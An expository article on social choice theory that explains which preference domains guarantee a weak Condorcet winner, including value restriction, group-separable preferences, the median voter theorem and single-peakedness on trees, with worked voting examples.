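# Preference domains that guarantee a weak Condorcet winner: value restriction, single-crossing and single-peakedness on trees

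## Weak Condorcet winners and what it means to restrict preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. A majority vote is enough when there are two options. For larger sets, the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in a 1785 treatise to compare the options two at a time and choose the one that wins every comparison, now called the Condorcet winner. He also noticed that some electorates have no such option. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that some option never loses a comparison if voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they lie from his or her favourite in either direction. Economists, and later computer scientists, have since found other conditions with the same effect.

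The options that voters rank are called alternatives. A ranking lists them from best to worst without ties, so abc means that a is first, b second and c last. A profile is a list of rankings of the same alternatives, one for each voter.

Three voters and three alternatives are enough to produce Condorcet's paradox. Suppose the votes are abc, bca and cab. The table shows which alternative each voter prefers in each pairwise comparison.

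| Comparison | Voter abc | Voter bca | Voter cab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, and whatever the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative. These three votes (abc, bca and cab) are the Condorcet profile. Condorcet's own treatment of such cases is on pages 56 to 61 of the treatise, according to *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023). Puppe and Slinko (2025) point out in their monograph *Condorcet Domains* that the same cycle appears in an electorate of any size if a third of the voters hold each of the three rankings. The other three rankings of a, b and c (acb, bac and cba) produce a cycle in the opposite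 direction.

A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. Puppe and Slinko take the profile abcd, bcda, cdab and let the group vote in stages. First b eliminates c, then a eliminates b, then d eliminates a. The group chooses d, although all three voters prefer c to d.

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that any pattern of pairwise majorities can occur if voters may rank the alternatives in any order. To make a beat b, he adds two voters. One ranks a first, b second and the remaining alternatives in some order, and the other ranks those remaining alternatives in the reverse order, followed by a and then b. The two voters agree that a is better than b and cancel each other out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair builds the whole pattern, ties included, with at most m(m−1) voters for m alternatives, the number that *What majority decisions are possible* gives for McGarvey's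 proof. With few voters, some patterns are impossible. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes one on 23 alternatives, each of which beats exactly eleven others, that five voters cannot produce. But three voters are enough to produce a cycle, so ruling out cycles requires limiting the rankings.

### Winners, weak winners and ties

Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) start from two relations between alternatives in their survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, which covers most of the known conditions. Under the strict majority relation, an alternative a beats b when more than half of the voters rank a above b. The weak majority relation also allows ties, so it holds between a and b when at least as many voters rank a above b as b above a.

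A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative. There can be at most one, because two of them would have to beat each other. A weak Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats or ties every other alternative.

The weaker notion is needed because majority comparisons can tie. Suppose there are two voters, one who ranks a above b and one who ranks b above a. Each alternative gets one vote, so both are weak Condorcet winners and neither is a Condorcet winner. With two voters, a Condorcet winner needs both votes in every comparison, so both voters must rank it first. A condition that guaranteed a Condorcet winner for every electorate would therefore have to forbid any two voters from having different favourites, which is far too restrictive. With an odd number of voters and no ties within rankings, no comparison can tie, and the two notions coincide.

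Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, observe that an alternative can be both a weak Condorcet winner and a weak Condorcet loser (one that beats nothing). If half of the voters hold some ranking and the other half hold its exact reverse, every alternative ties with every other, so all of them are both. A less degenerate case has six voters with the rankings xyzw, xyzw, xzwy, zwyx, wyzx and wyzx. Three voters rank x first and three rank it last, so x ties 3–3 with everything. Since y beats z, z beats w and w beats y, each by 4–2, x is the only weak Condorcet winner. Barberà and Bossert propose an intermediate notion, which also requires the winner to beat at least one rival. Their objection to using weak winners as a standard for choosing has force, but it does not bear on whether weak winners exist. The problem also cannot arise when the number of voters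 is odd and no voter's ranking contains ties.

Most proofs that a weak Condorcet winner exists rely on the strict majority relation being transitive, meaning that whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. Consider a walk that starts at any alternative and repeatedly moves to one that beats the current one. Because there are finitely many alternatives, the walk either stops at one that nothing beats, which is a weak Condorcet winner, or returns to one it has already visited. A return would mean a cycle, which transitivity rules out because an alternative in the cycle would have to beat itself. Barberà and Bossert use the same walk to show that an electorate can lack even their intermediate winner only if it has a cycle or ties on every pair.

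The distinction between the strict and weak majority relations matters because the strict one can be transitive when the weak one is not. Elkind and colleagues give the four votes bac, bac, cba and cba. Here a ties with c and c ties with b, but all four voters prefer b to a, so the weak relation is not transitive. The strict relation is transitive because b beating a is the only strict majority preference. Both b and c are weak Condorcet winners.

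A transitive majority relation is sufficient for a weak Condorcet winner, but not necessary. In another profile from Elkind and colleagues, six voters rank five alternatives as acdeb, abdec, ecdab, bacde, decba and becda. Here c beats d, d beats e and e beats c, each by 4–2. But a and b tie 3–3 with each other and with c, d and e, so both are weak Condorcet winners. (The survey has a and b beating c, d and e, but the six votes as printed give ties.) A winner can also beat every alternative in a cycle. Adding a new alternative w at the top of every vote in the Condorcet profile gives the votes wabc, wbca and wcab. All three voters prefer w to everything else, while the majority cycle among a, b and c remains.

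### Two meanings of "domain"

A condition that guarantees a weak Condorcet winner is a domain restriction, and the literature uses the word "domain" for two different things.

Elkind and colleagues treat a domain restriction as a set of profiles, so it admits or excludes each list of votes as a whole. In much of the older literature, and in Puppe and Slinko's monograph, a domain is a set of rankings, and each voter may pick any ranking in the set regardless of what the others pick. The set of all profiles that voters can form this way is a product domain.

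Single-peakedness comes in both forms, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) explain in *Arrow on domain conditions*. If the line is known in advance, with b between a and c, the condition allows each voter four rankings (abc, bac, bca and cba) and forbids the two that put b last. Voters choose independently among the four, so the result is a product domain. Alternatively, one can admit every profile that is single-peaked on some line, without fixing the line in advance. No ranking is then forbidden on its own, because each of the six fits some line, but the condition restricts which rankings can occur together. Suppose one voter has abc and another has bca, so that c and a have each come last once. Only the two ends of a line can come last, so a third voter cannot put b last, which rules out cab. This second domain is not a product domain, because if voters could choose freely among all six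 rankings, they could produce the Condorcet profile.

The difference between a profile and a set of rankings also affects what a condition has to achieve. Suppose that three of five voters have the ranking abc, one has bca and one has cab. All three rankings of the Condorcet profile are present, yet a beats b by 4–1 and c by 3–2, so a is the Condorcet winner. The set of these three rankings still doesn't guarantee a Condorcet winner, because an electorate that held each of them equally often would have a majority cycle. Puppe and Slinko make this point about value restriction, the condition that in every three alternatives some member never comes first, or never second, or never third among the three. Value restriction is both necessary and sufficient for a set of rankings to give every electorate with an odd number of voters a transitive majority relation, but a single profile can have a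 transitive majority relation without satisfying it.

Puppe and Slinko call a set of rankings with that property (every odd-sized electorate drawn from it has a transitive majority relation) a Condorcet domain. Although the definition covers only odd electorates, it also rules out majority cycles in even ones. When rankings have no ties, every winning margin in an even electorate is an even number, so it is at least two votes. If such an electorate had a cycle, adding one voter with any ranking from the set would reduce each margin by at most one. The cycle would then survive in an odd electorate, contradicting the definition. Every electorate drawn from a Condorcet domain is therefore free of cycles and has a weak Condorcet winner.

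Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, call a set of rankings "weak Condorcet" when every electorate with an odd number of voters drawn from it has a Condorcet winner. "Weak" here means that the set guarantees less than transitivity, not that it allows ties. For example, the rankings wabc, wbca and wcab form such a set because w always wins, even though the majorities among a, b and c may cycle.

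The two uses of the word are equivalent. If some even electorate drawn from a set had no weak Condorcet winner, every alternative would lose to some other by at least two votes. Adding one more voter from the set would not overturn any of these defeats, so the resulting odd electorate would have no Condorcet winner. A set that is weak Condorcet in the sense of Faliszewski and colleagues therefore gives every electorate, odd or even, a weak Condorcet winner. The converse holds because odd electorates have no ties. The argument requires that we can add a voter with a ranking from the set, which a product domain allows but an arbitrary set of profiles may not.

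### Heredity and smaller domains

If a domain is defined as a set of profiles, then the set of all profiles that have a weak Condorcet winner counts as a domain restriction. This restriction guarantees a weak Condorcet winner by definition, but it is not very useful, because it reveals little about how individual voters think, and checking whether an electorate satisfies it amounts to counting the votes. It also lacks a property that many of the better-known conditions have.

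That property is heredity. A domain is hereditary if its profiles stay in it when any voters or alternatives are removed. Black's single-peakedness is hereditary, because removing a voter doesn't change the others' rankings, and removing an alternative leaves the rest in the same order on the line. The domain of all profiles with a weak Condorcet winner is not hereditary, as Elkind and colleagues show with the four votes abc, abc, bca and cab. Here a beats b by 3–1 and ties 2–2 with c, so a is a weak Condorcet winner. Removing one of the two abc voters leaves the Condorcet profile, in which every alternative loses to another. Removing an alternative can have the same effect. In the votes wabc, wbca and wcab, w is the Condorcet winner, but removing w again leaves the Condorcet profile.

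Heredity thus makes a guarantee considerably stronger. If every profile in a hereditary domain has a weak Condorcet winner, removing that winner leaves a profile that also has one, and so on down to the last alternative. No profile in the domain can contain a Condorcet profile, meaning three voters whose rankings of some three alternatives form the cycle, because deleting all other voters and alternatives would leave a profile with no weak Condorcet winner.

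Making a domain smaller differs from deleting voters or alternatives because it removes whole profiles and leaves the rest unchanged. If every profile in a domain has a weak Condorcet winner, so does every profile in any domain contained in it. This rule does not require heredity. It also applies to sets of rankings, since forbidding more rankings can only reduce the profiles that voters can form. To prove the guarantee for a narrow condition, it is therefore enough to show that the condition is included in a broader one for which the guarantee is already proven. Conversely, a single profile without a weak Condorcet winner breaks the guarantee for every domain that contains it.

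## Value restriction

In *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, Amartya Sen (1966) introduced value restriction, a condition that covers most of those known at the time. It requires that every set of three alternatives (a triple) include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. The alternative and the position may differ between triples.

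Sen presented value restriction as more general than four earlier conditions: the single-peaked preferences of Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow, two conditions by the economist Ken-ichi Inada, and Benjamin Ward's "Latin-square-less" preferences. The Latin square in Ward's term is the Condorcet profile. If each voter's ranking is written as a column, the three rankings form a square in which every alternative appears once in each row and column.

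### The forbidden profile

A triple a, b, c can satisfy the condition in nine ways, one for each choice of an alternative and a position it never takes. Each way rules out two rankings. For instance, if a never comes first, no voter ranks the three abc or acb.

The six possible rankings form two cycles, (abc, bca, cab) and (acb, bac, cba). Within each cycle, every alternative takes every position exactly once, so each of the nine restrictions removes exactly one ranking from each cycle. Conversely, removing any one ranking from each cycle produces one of the nine restrictions. The table shows this correspondence, which Elsholtz and List (2005) set out in a slightly different form in *A simple proof of Sen’s possibility theorem on majority decisions*.

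| | acb missing | bac missing | cba missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc missing | a never first | c never third | b never second |
| bca missing | c never second | b never first | a never third |
| cab missing | b never third | a never second | c never first |

A triple therefore violates the condition exactly when all three rankings of one cycle occur. Three voters with those rankings form a Condorcet profile, whichever cycle it is, because swapping two letters turns one cycle into the other. So a profile is value-restricted if and only if no three voters and three alternatives in it form a Condorcet profile.

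Value restriction is hereditary because deleting voters or alternatives cannot create a Condorcet profile. It is also the largest hereditary domain that guarantees a weak Condorcet winner, since no profile in any such domain can contain a Condorcet profile.

### Why some alternative is always unbeaten

Suppose that in some profile a beats b and b beats c, but a does not beat c. Then more than half of the voters prefer a to b, more than half prefer b to c, and at least half prefer c to a. Two groups must overlap if one contains more than half of the voters and the other at least half. So every two of these three groups share a voter:

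- A voter who prefers a to b and b to c has the ranking abc.
- A voter who prefers b to c and c to a has the ranking bca.
- A voter who prefers c to a and a to b has the ranking cab.

These three voters form a Condorcet profile, so the full profile is not value-restricted. In a value-restricted profile, a must therefore beat c. This makes the strict majority relation transitive, so there is a weak Condorcet winner.

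The proof works for any number of voters. Elkind et al. and Elsholtz and List state the result only for an odd number, and Sen's own theorem has a similar proviso, because they also want the weak majority relation to be transitive. With an even number of voters, it may not be. For example, the votes bac, bac, cba and cba contain only two different rankings, so they cannot include a Condorcet profile, yet their weak majority relation is not transitive. The proviso is unnecessary if the aim is only to find an unbeaten alternative.

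Ties also affect how one can prove such results. Elsholtz and List first exclude cycles of three alternatives and then show that any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three. The second step requires that no two alternatives tie. With the four votes abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by 3–1, while a ties with c and b ties with d. No three alternatives form a cycle, yet every alternative loses to another, so there is no weak Condorcet winner. Jain (2021), in *Domain Conditions and Social Rationality*, notes that the absence of cycles in every triple does not rule out longer cycles. Transitivity of the strict relation, by contrast, is a property of triples, so it can be proved one triple at a time. In the example it fails for a, b and c, because a beats b and b beats c but a only ties with c. The first three voters form a Condorcet profile on these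 alternatives.

The idea behind value restriction also applies to voting on logically connected propositions, where the majority's judgments can contradict each other. Dietrich and List (2010) study this problem in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, and their most general condition for consistent majority judgments generalises Sen's value restriction.

### Using the same position in every triple

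Elkind and colleagues distinguish three stronger conditions, in which the excluded position is the same for every triple. A profile is best-restricted if every triple has an alternative that never comes first, medium-restricted if every triple has one that never comes second, and worst-restricted if every triple has one that never comes third. Each condition implies value restriction and therefore guarantees a weak Condorcet winner.

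The three forms of value restriction describe different patterns of opinion. An alternative that never comes third is a compromise that every voter prefers to at least one of the other two. An alternative that never comes first is nobody's favourite of the three. One that never comes second is divisive, because each voter ranks it either above both of the others or below both.

Worst-restriction is Arrow's form of single-peakedness. Preferences over three alternatives on a line are single-peaked exactly when no voter ranks the middle one last. Black's form requires one line for all the alternatives, while Arrow's allows a different line for each triple. Puppe and Slinko (2024) call Arrow's form local single-peakedness in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*.

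Elkind and colleagues use the votes abcd and dbca to show that a worst-restricted profile need not be single-peaked. Two voters can rank at most two members of a triple last, so every two-voter profile is worst-restricted. If these votes were single-peaked on a line, a and d would be at its ends, because each is ranked last once. The alternative b would also be next to both a and d, because each voter's top two must be adjacent. This is impossible because c must also lie between a and d.

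According to Mintz-Woo's (2009) lecture slides, *“A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions” by Amartya K. Sen*, Inada (1964) proved in *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule* that the weaker form, single-peakedness on every triple, makes the majority relation transitive when the number of voters is odd. Inada proved the same for single-caved preferences, in which each voter has a least favourite point on the line and likes alternatives more the further they lie from it. Residents of a long road might rank sites for a landfill this way. Of any three alternatives, the middle one then never comes first, so single-caved profiles are best-restricted. Reversing every vote turns a worst-restricted profile into a best-restricted one and leaves a medium-restricted profile medium-restricted.

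Value restriction is broader than these conditions combined, because the position that some alternative never takes may differ from triple to triple. Consider the four votes abcdef, acbedf, bcaefd and cbafed. Among a, b and c, each alternative comes first at least once and last at least once, but a never comes second. Among d, e and f, each comes first at least once and second at least once, but e never comes last. Any other triple has two alternatives from one of these groups and one from the other. Since every voter ranks a, b and c above d, e and f, the one from the other group always comes first or always comes last in the triple. The profile is therefore value-restricted, although it is not best-, medium- or worst-restricted. Its weak Condorcet winners are a, b and c, which tie with each other and beat the rest.

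### Group-separable preferences

Group-separability, Inada's other condition, is a special case of medium-restriction. Preferences are group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives splits into two groups such that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.

Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with four voters who rank six cities.

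| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Austin, Calgary, Bergen, Nice, Madrid, Lisbon |
| 2 | Nice, Madrid, Lisbon, Bergen, Austin, Calgary |
| 3 | Calgary, Austin, Nice, Madrid, Lisbon, Bergen |
| 4 | Bergen, Lisbon, Madrid, Nice, Calgary, Austin |

The first split is by continent. Voters 1 and 3 rank both North American cities above all the European ones, and voters 2 and 4 do the opposite. North America then splits into Austin and Calgary. Europe splits into Bergen and the south, the south into Nice and the Iberian cities, and the Iberian cities into Madrid and Lisbon. Each voter's ranking is determined by which side the voter ranks higher at each of the five splits. These splits are enough to check the definition for every set of cities, because the first split that separates any members of a set divides the set as the definition requires.

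We can also use the splits to find a winner. At each split, we keep a group that at least half of the voters prefer and discard the other, until one city remains. The continents tie 2–2, so we may keep either. If we keep Europe, the next split is between Bergen and the south, which also tie 2–2. If we keep the south, Nice beats the Iberian cities 3–1 and is the only city left.

Nice is a weak Condorcet winner. Every other city dropped out at a split where at least half of the voters preferred the group containing Nice, and all of those voters rank Nice above that city. Resolving the ties differently leads to Austin, Calgary or Bergen, which are weak Condorcet winners for the same reason. Madrid and Lisbon both lose to Nice. (Elkind and colleagues conclude that the weak majority relation of a group-separable profile is transitive too, but their own example contradicts this. Madrid ties with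 Bergen and Bergen ties with Nice, yet Nice beats Madrid.)

Every group-separable profile is medium-restricted because splitting three alternatives leaves one of them alone, and no voter can place that one between the other two. The converse fails for the votes abcd and cadb, another example from Elkind and colleagues. With two voters, at most two members of any triple can come second, so the profile is medium-restricted. It is not group-separable, because the first voter's ranking only allows the four alternatives to be split by separating {a}, {a, b} or {a, b, c} from the rest, and the second voter ranks none of these groups entirely above or entirely below the other alternatives. Value restriction still guarantees a weak Condorcet winner, and here both a and c are weak Condorcet winners.

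### When voters choose freely from a list

Conditions on triples also help determine which sets of rankings guarantee a transitive majority relation when each voter may choose any ranking in the set. Inada (1969), in *The Simple Majority Decision Rule*, aimed to list all such sets. For rankings without ties and an odd number of voters, at least three, every profile in a product domain has a transitive majority relation if and only if every profile in that domain is value-restricted.

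The proof that Elkind and colleagues give takes a set of rankings that violates the condition and builds a cycle from it. Such a set contains three rankings that order some a, b and c as abc, bca and cab. Write the number of voters as 2s + 3, where s is zero or more. Let s + 1 voters choose the first ranking, s + 1 the second and one the third. Then:

- a beats b by s + 2 votes to s + 1.
- b beats c by 2s + 2 votes to 1.
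- c beats a by s + 2 votes to s + 1.

So the majority relation is cyclic, and a product domain with a transitive one cannot contain the three rankings.

A similar count works for any even number of voters from four up if we require only the strict relation to be transitive. With 2k voters, let k choose abc, k − 1 choose bca and one choose cab. Then a beats b by k + 1 votes to k − 1, and b beats c by 2k − 1 votes to 1, but a and c tie, so the strict relation is not transitive. With two voters it is always transitive, because one alternative beats another only if both voters agree.

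Under this result, there are nine maximal sets of rankings for three alternatives, one for each cell of the earlier table. Each set contains the four rankings that its cell does not exclude, and adding a fifth would complete one of the cycles. Puppe and Slinko note in their 2024 survey that the nine sets reduce to three types if we ignore the names of the alternatives. The theorem concerns transitivity rather than the existence of a winner. For example, the rankings wabc, wbca and wcab violate value restriction, but w always wins.

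Jain explains that, in theorems of this kind, a condition counts as necessary if every set of rankings that violates it allows at least one profile that fails, and that this is "not a necessary condition in the sense of logic". For example, the earlier electorate with three votes abc, one bca and one cab violates value restriction but has no cycle. If one of the abc voters switches to bca, the same three rankings occur, but the profile is now the construction above with s = 1, in which a beats b by 3–2, b beats c by 4–1 and c beats a by 3–2.

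No condition that depends only on which rankings occur can distinguish these two profiles. Elsholtz and List call such conditions "simple" and suggest that value restriction is the most general simple condition that prevents cycles. This is correct if the electorate can be any size. If a collection of rankings includes a Condorcet profile, a cycle occurs when each of the profile's three rankings has enough voters and every other ranking has only one. A more general condition must therefore count voters. Elsholtz and List show, for example, that a majority cycle requires each of the three rankings to have more voters than its exact reverse. The weaker conditions that compare opposite rankings build on this fact.

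Value restriction allows more profiles than narrower conditions such as single-peakedness and still prevents cycles, so some authors have concluded that the narrower conditions are of little interest. Elkind and colleagues consider this conclusion fair if avoiding cycles is the only goal. But value restriction gives too little structure for many other purposes, such as quickly computing the result under rules that elect a whole committee.

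### Voters who rank alternatives equally

Sen's original theorem allows ties within a voter's ranking. An alternative a beats b when more voters prefer a to b than prefer b to a. Tied alternatives can hold more than one position. If a voter ranks a and b equally and above c, both a and b count as first and as second. A voter who is indifferent among all three would put every alternative in every position, so Sen applies value restriction only to the concerned voters for each triple, those who are not indifferent among all three alternatives.

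Some alternative is still unbeaten, whatever the number of voters. Groups that prefer one alternative to another may now be small, so they need not overlap, but Elsholtz and List's method of adding up votes gives a similar proof. Suppose again that a beats b and b beats c, but a does not beat c. Give each voter one point for preferring a to b, minus one for preferring b to a and zero for a tie, and add a score for b against c in the same way. The sum of all voters' scores is positive because a beats b and b beats c. So some voter has a positive score, and this voter must rank a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, without ranking all three equally.

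Scoring b against c and c against a gives a concerned voter who ranks the alternatives b, c, a, possibly with a tie. Scoring c against a and a against b gives one who ranks them c, a, b. Every alternative takes every position among these three voters, which contradicts value restriction. The strict majority relation is therefore transitive.

For the weak relation to be transitive too, Sen requires the number of concerned voters to be odd for every triple. Mintz-Woo's slides outline a proof that shows where this matters. Suppose that a beats or ties b, b beats or ties c, and c beats or ties a. Value restriction implies that one of the three orders is missing among the concerned voters, say a, b, c. On each comparison, a voter scores 1 for preferring the first alternative, −1 for preferring the second, and 0 for a tie. No voter can then have a positive combined score on the first two comparisons,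 but the sum over all voters is at least zero, so every voter's combined score is zero. Each concerned voter therefore ranks b either strictly above both others or strictly below both. Since a beats or ties b, at least as many of these voters rank b last as first. Since b beats or ties c, at least as many rank b first as last. The two groups are therefore equal in size, so the number of concerned voters is even, which Sen's condition rules out.

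Black overlooked this point in a 1958 book. According to Mintz-Woo, he allowed complete indifference there but required only that the total number of voters be odd. Mintz-Woo's counterexample has three voters. One ranks the alternatives bac, another ranks them acb, and the third is indifferent among all three. These preferences are single-peaked on a line with a in the middle. But c ties with b and b ties with a, while a beats c 2–0. (The slides have c beating a, although both concerned voters prefer a.) Only two voters are concerned, so Sen's proviso fails. Both a and b are still weak Condorcet winners.

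Elsholtz and List instead require that, for each pair of alternatives, an odd number of voters have a strict preference between the two. This proviso rules out majority ties and is easier to check than Sen's. Neither proviso implies the other.

Ties also make room for safe sets of rankings that violate value restriction. Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, determined which sets of rankings guarantee an unbeaten alternative in every subset of the alternatives, for electorates of any size. Every triple must satisfy at least one of the following conditions:

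- Value restriction holds among the concerned voters.
- Limited agreement holds, which means that the triple contains some x and y such that no voter ranks x below y.
- Extremal restriction holds. If any voter has a strict ranking of the triple, say abc, then every voter who prefers c to a must have the exact reverse, cba.

Limited agreement can hold without value restriction. Suppose one voter ranks a and b equally above c, another ranks c above a and b equally, and a third ranks a above c and c above b. Counting ties, every alternative takes every position, so value restriction fails, but limited agreement holds because nobody ranks a below b. The Condorcet winner is a, which beats b 1–0 and c 2–1.

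Extremal restriction holds automatically when every voter only sorts the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable, because no such voter has a strict ranking of three alternatives. One alternative beats another exactly when more voters find it acceptable, since voters who accept both or neither are indifferent. The majority relation therefore orders the alternatives by their number of approvals and cannot cycle.

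Without ties, both of these conditions are special cases of value restriction. If nobody ranks x below y, then y never comes first. Extremal restriction allows at most one ranking from each of the two cycles, so it permits at most two of the six rankings of a triple, while value restriction permits up to four. Jain reports that extremal restriction on a set of rankings is necessary and sufficient for the weak majority relation to be transitive in every electorate of a given even size. Guaranteeing a transitive relation in even electorates is thus much more restrictive than guaranteeing an unbeaten alternative. Jain also gives exact conditions for the strict relation, which are the same for any number of voters from five upwards and somewhat looser for three or four.

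All these theorems assume that voters choose from the same set of rankings. In *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule*, Barberà and Ehlers (2007) consider voters who cannot tell some alternatives apart and must therefore rank them equally. These alternatives can differ from voter to voter. Barberà and Ehlers find a necessary and sufficient condition for the strict majority relation to be transitive in this setting, and conclude that the condition is independent of all previously studied restrictions.

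## Single-peaked preferences on a line and on a tree

Value restriction guarantees that a weak Condorcet winner exists but does not identify it. Duncan Black's older condition, single-peakedness on a line, admits fewer profiles but lets us find the winner from the voters' favourites alone. Black's 1948 article was about committees that decide by vote. Vlek's *Duncan Black* quotes the line that "there is no part of economic theory which applies" to this case.

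The condition suits choices of a quantity, such as a tax rate or a thermostat setting. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% will presumably prefer 40% to 70%. In general, a voter with single-peaked preferences prefers the nearer of any two alternatives on the same side of their favourite. The voter may rank alternatives on opposite sides in either order, so the politician may rank 40% above or below 10%. The condition depends only on the order of the alternatives on the line, not on the distances between them.

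An equivalent definition uses valleys. An alternative b is a valley in a voter's ranking if it lies between two alternatives that the voter prefers to it. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley:

- Suppose the ranking is single-peaked and b lies between a and c. If the favourite is b, the voter prefers b to both. If the favourite is on a's side of b, then b is nearer to it than c is, so the voter prefers b to c. The same reasoning applies on c's side. So b is never a valley.
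- Suppose the ranking is not single-peaked. Then the voter prefers some alternative a to an alternative b that lies between a and the favourite. Both neighbours in this trio rank above b, so b is a valley.

It is enough to look for valleys among three consecutive alternatives. If b is a valley between a and c, the alternative that the voter likes least in the stretch from a to c cannot be a or c, because b ranks below both. It therefore lies strictly between them, and the voter prefers both of its immediate neighbours to it.

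### The median voter theorem

Suppose 2k + 1 voters are arranged from left to right by the position of their favourites, and let c be the favourite of the median voter, number k + 1. The median voter and the k voters further right all have their favourites at c or to its right, so they prefer c to any alternative on its left. These k + 1 voters form a majority, so c beats every alternative to its left. By the same argument, c beats every alternative to its right. The median voter's favourite is therefore the Condorcet winner, a result now called the median voter theorem.

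With 2k voters, the two middle voters are k and k + 1. The weak Condorcet winners are their favourites and every alternative between them. Any alternative in this stretch gets at least k votes against an alternative to its left, from voters k + 1 to 2k, and at least k votes against one to its right, from voters 1 to k. An alternative to the left of the stretch loses to voter k's favourite, because voters k to 2k all prefer that favourite. Similarly, an alternative to the right loses to the favourite of voter k + 1.

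Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters and the alternatives a, b, c, d and e, in that order on the line. Two voters have a as their favourite, one has b, two have d and one has e. The middle voters are the third and fourth, whose favourites are b and d, so b, c and d are all weak Condorcet winners, even though c is nobody's favourite. These three tie 3–3 with each other, while a loses to b by 4–2 and e loses to d by 5–1. These results hold for any single-peaked rankings with these favourites.

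When the number of voters is even, we can find a weak Condorcet winner by removing any one voter and taking the Condorcet winner of the rest. This alternative wins each comparison among the remaining voters by at least one vote, so restoring the removed voter can at most turn a win into a tie. This method may not find all the weak Condorcet winners. In the example, removing a voter whose favourite is a gives d, and removing the voter whose favourite is e gives b, but no removal gives c, which is also a weak Condorcet winner.

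The theorem also gives a complete majority ranking when the number of voters is odd, because we can delete the winner and apply the theorem again to the remaining alternatives. Take the votes abcd, bcda and cbad, which are single-peaked on a line in alphabetical order. The favourites are a, b and c, so b wins. Without b, the favourites are a, c and c, so c comes next. Between a and d, two of the three voters prefer a. The majority ranking is therefore bcad, which is single-peaked on the same line, although no voter holds it. The median voter can change as we delete alternatives.

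Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable in several dimensions, but only if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Letting the line branch into a tree also relaxes Black's condition, and it keeps simple majority rule.

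### From a line to a tree

By 1969, work by Inada and by Sen and Pattanaik had identified which sets of rankings make the strict majority relation transitive. Gabrielle Demange (1982) asked which sets guarantee a majority winner even when the majority relation is not transitive. In *Single-peaked orders on a tree*, she proposed generalising Black's line to a tree.

A tree is a network in which exactly one path connects any two points. Here the points are the alternatives, and directly linked alternatives are neighbours. An alternative with only one neighbour is a leaf. A ranking is single-peaked on the tree if the voter prefers a to b whenever a lies on the path from the voter's favourite to b. A line is a tree without branches.

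The natural example is choosing a site on a branching road network. Peters, Yu and colleagues (2020) mention a hospital or a convenience store in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree*. If the roads form no loops, a resident who travels to a distant site passes all the sites on the way and prefers each of them to the distant one.

Trees can also describe political parties that almost fit on a line. Elkind and colleagues point out that it can be hard to say whether an environmental party is further left than a women's rights party. A tree can keep the moderate parties in a row and attach these two as separate leaves at the left end. Moderate voters can then rank the two in either order.

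Preferences based only on distance don't allow this freedom, because everyone at the same point of the network then has the same ranking. Buechel (2013), in *Condorcet winners on median spaces*, considers the assumption that only distance matters natural for geographic locations but highly questionable for policies, because two voters with the same moderate position may well disagree about which extremists are worse. Single-peakedness on a tree allows this disagreement.

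The equivalent definitions for a line carry over to trees. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree exactly when it has no valley along any path, or equivalently when the voter's top k alternatives are connected for every k. To prove the second equivalence, suppose the ranking is single-peaked and b is among the top k. Every other alternative on the path from the favourite to b ranks above b, so the whole path is in the top k, which is therefore connected. Conversely, suppose the voter ranks b above some a on the path from the favourite to b. Then the alternatives ranked at or above b include both ends of that path but not a, so they are not connected.

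### An alternative that no neighbour beats

Demange proved that every profile that is single-peaked on a tree has a weak Condorcet winner. One proof, which Elkind and colleagues give for an odd number of voters, needs only the majority votes between neighbouring alternatives. Each link of the tree gets an arrow from the winner of the pairwise vote to the loser, or no arrow if the two tie.

Some alternative has no arrow pointing at it. We can find one by starting at any alternative and repeatedly moving to a neighbour that beats the current one, for as long as such a neighbour exists. In a tree, this walk could return to an earlier alternative only by going back along a link. That would require two adjacent alternatives to beat each other, which is impossible, so the walk never revisits an alternative and must eventually stop.

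Let c be the alternative where it stops, let d be any other alternative, and let x be the neighbour of c on the path to d. Since x does not beat c, at least half of the voters prefer c to x. If x is d, we are done. Otherwise, x lies between c and d, and a voter who prefers c to x must also prefer x to d, because x would otherwise be a valley. These voters therefore prefer c to d. No alternative beats c, so c is a weak Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, c beats every neighbour by a strict majority, so by the same argument it beats every other alternative.

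A tree with m alternatives has m − 1 links, so this method needs at most m − 1 pairwise votes. Comparing every pair would take m(m − 1)/2. For seven alternatives, that is at most 6 votes instead of 21.

### Counting favourites on each branch

Like the median voter theorem, another proof uses only the voters' favourites. Removing an alternative c from the tree splits the other alternatives into branches, one for each neighbour of c. The alternative c is a weak Condorcet winner exactly when no branch contains the favourites of more than half of the voters.

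To see why, let y be a neighbour of c. If a voter's favourite is on y's branch, then y lies on the path from that favourite to c, so the voter prefers y to c. For every other voter, c lies on the path from the favourite to y, so the voter prefers c to y. The number of votes for y against c is thus the number of favourites on y's branch. If a branch has more than half of the favourites, the neighbour of c on that branch beats c. If no branch has more than half, take any alternative d other than c. At least half of the voters have their favourites outside d's branch. The path from each of those favourites to d passes through c, so these voters prefer c to d.

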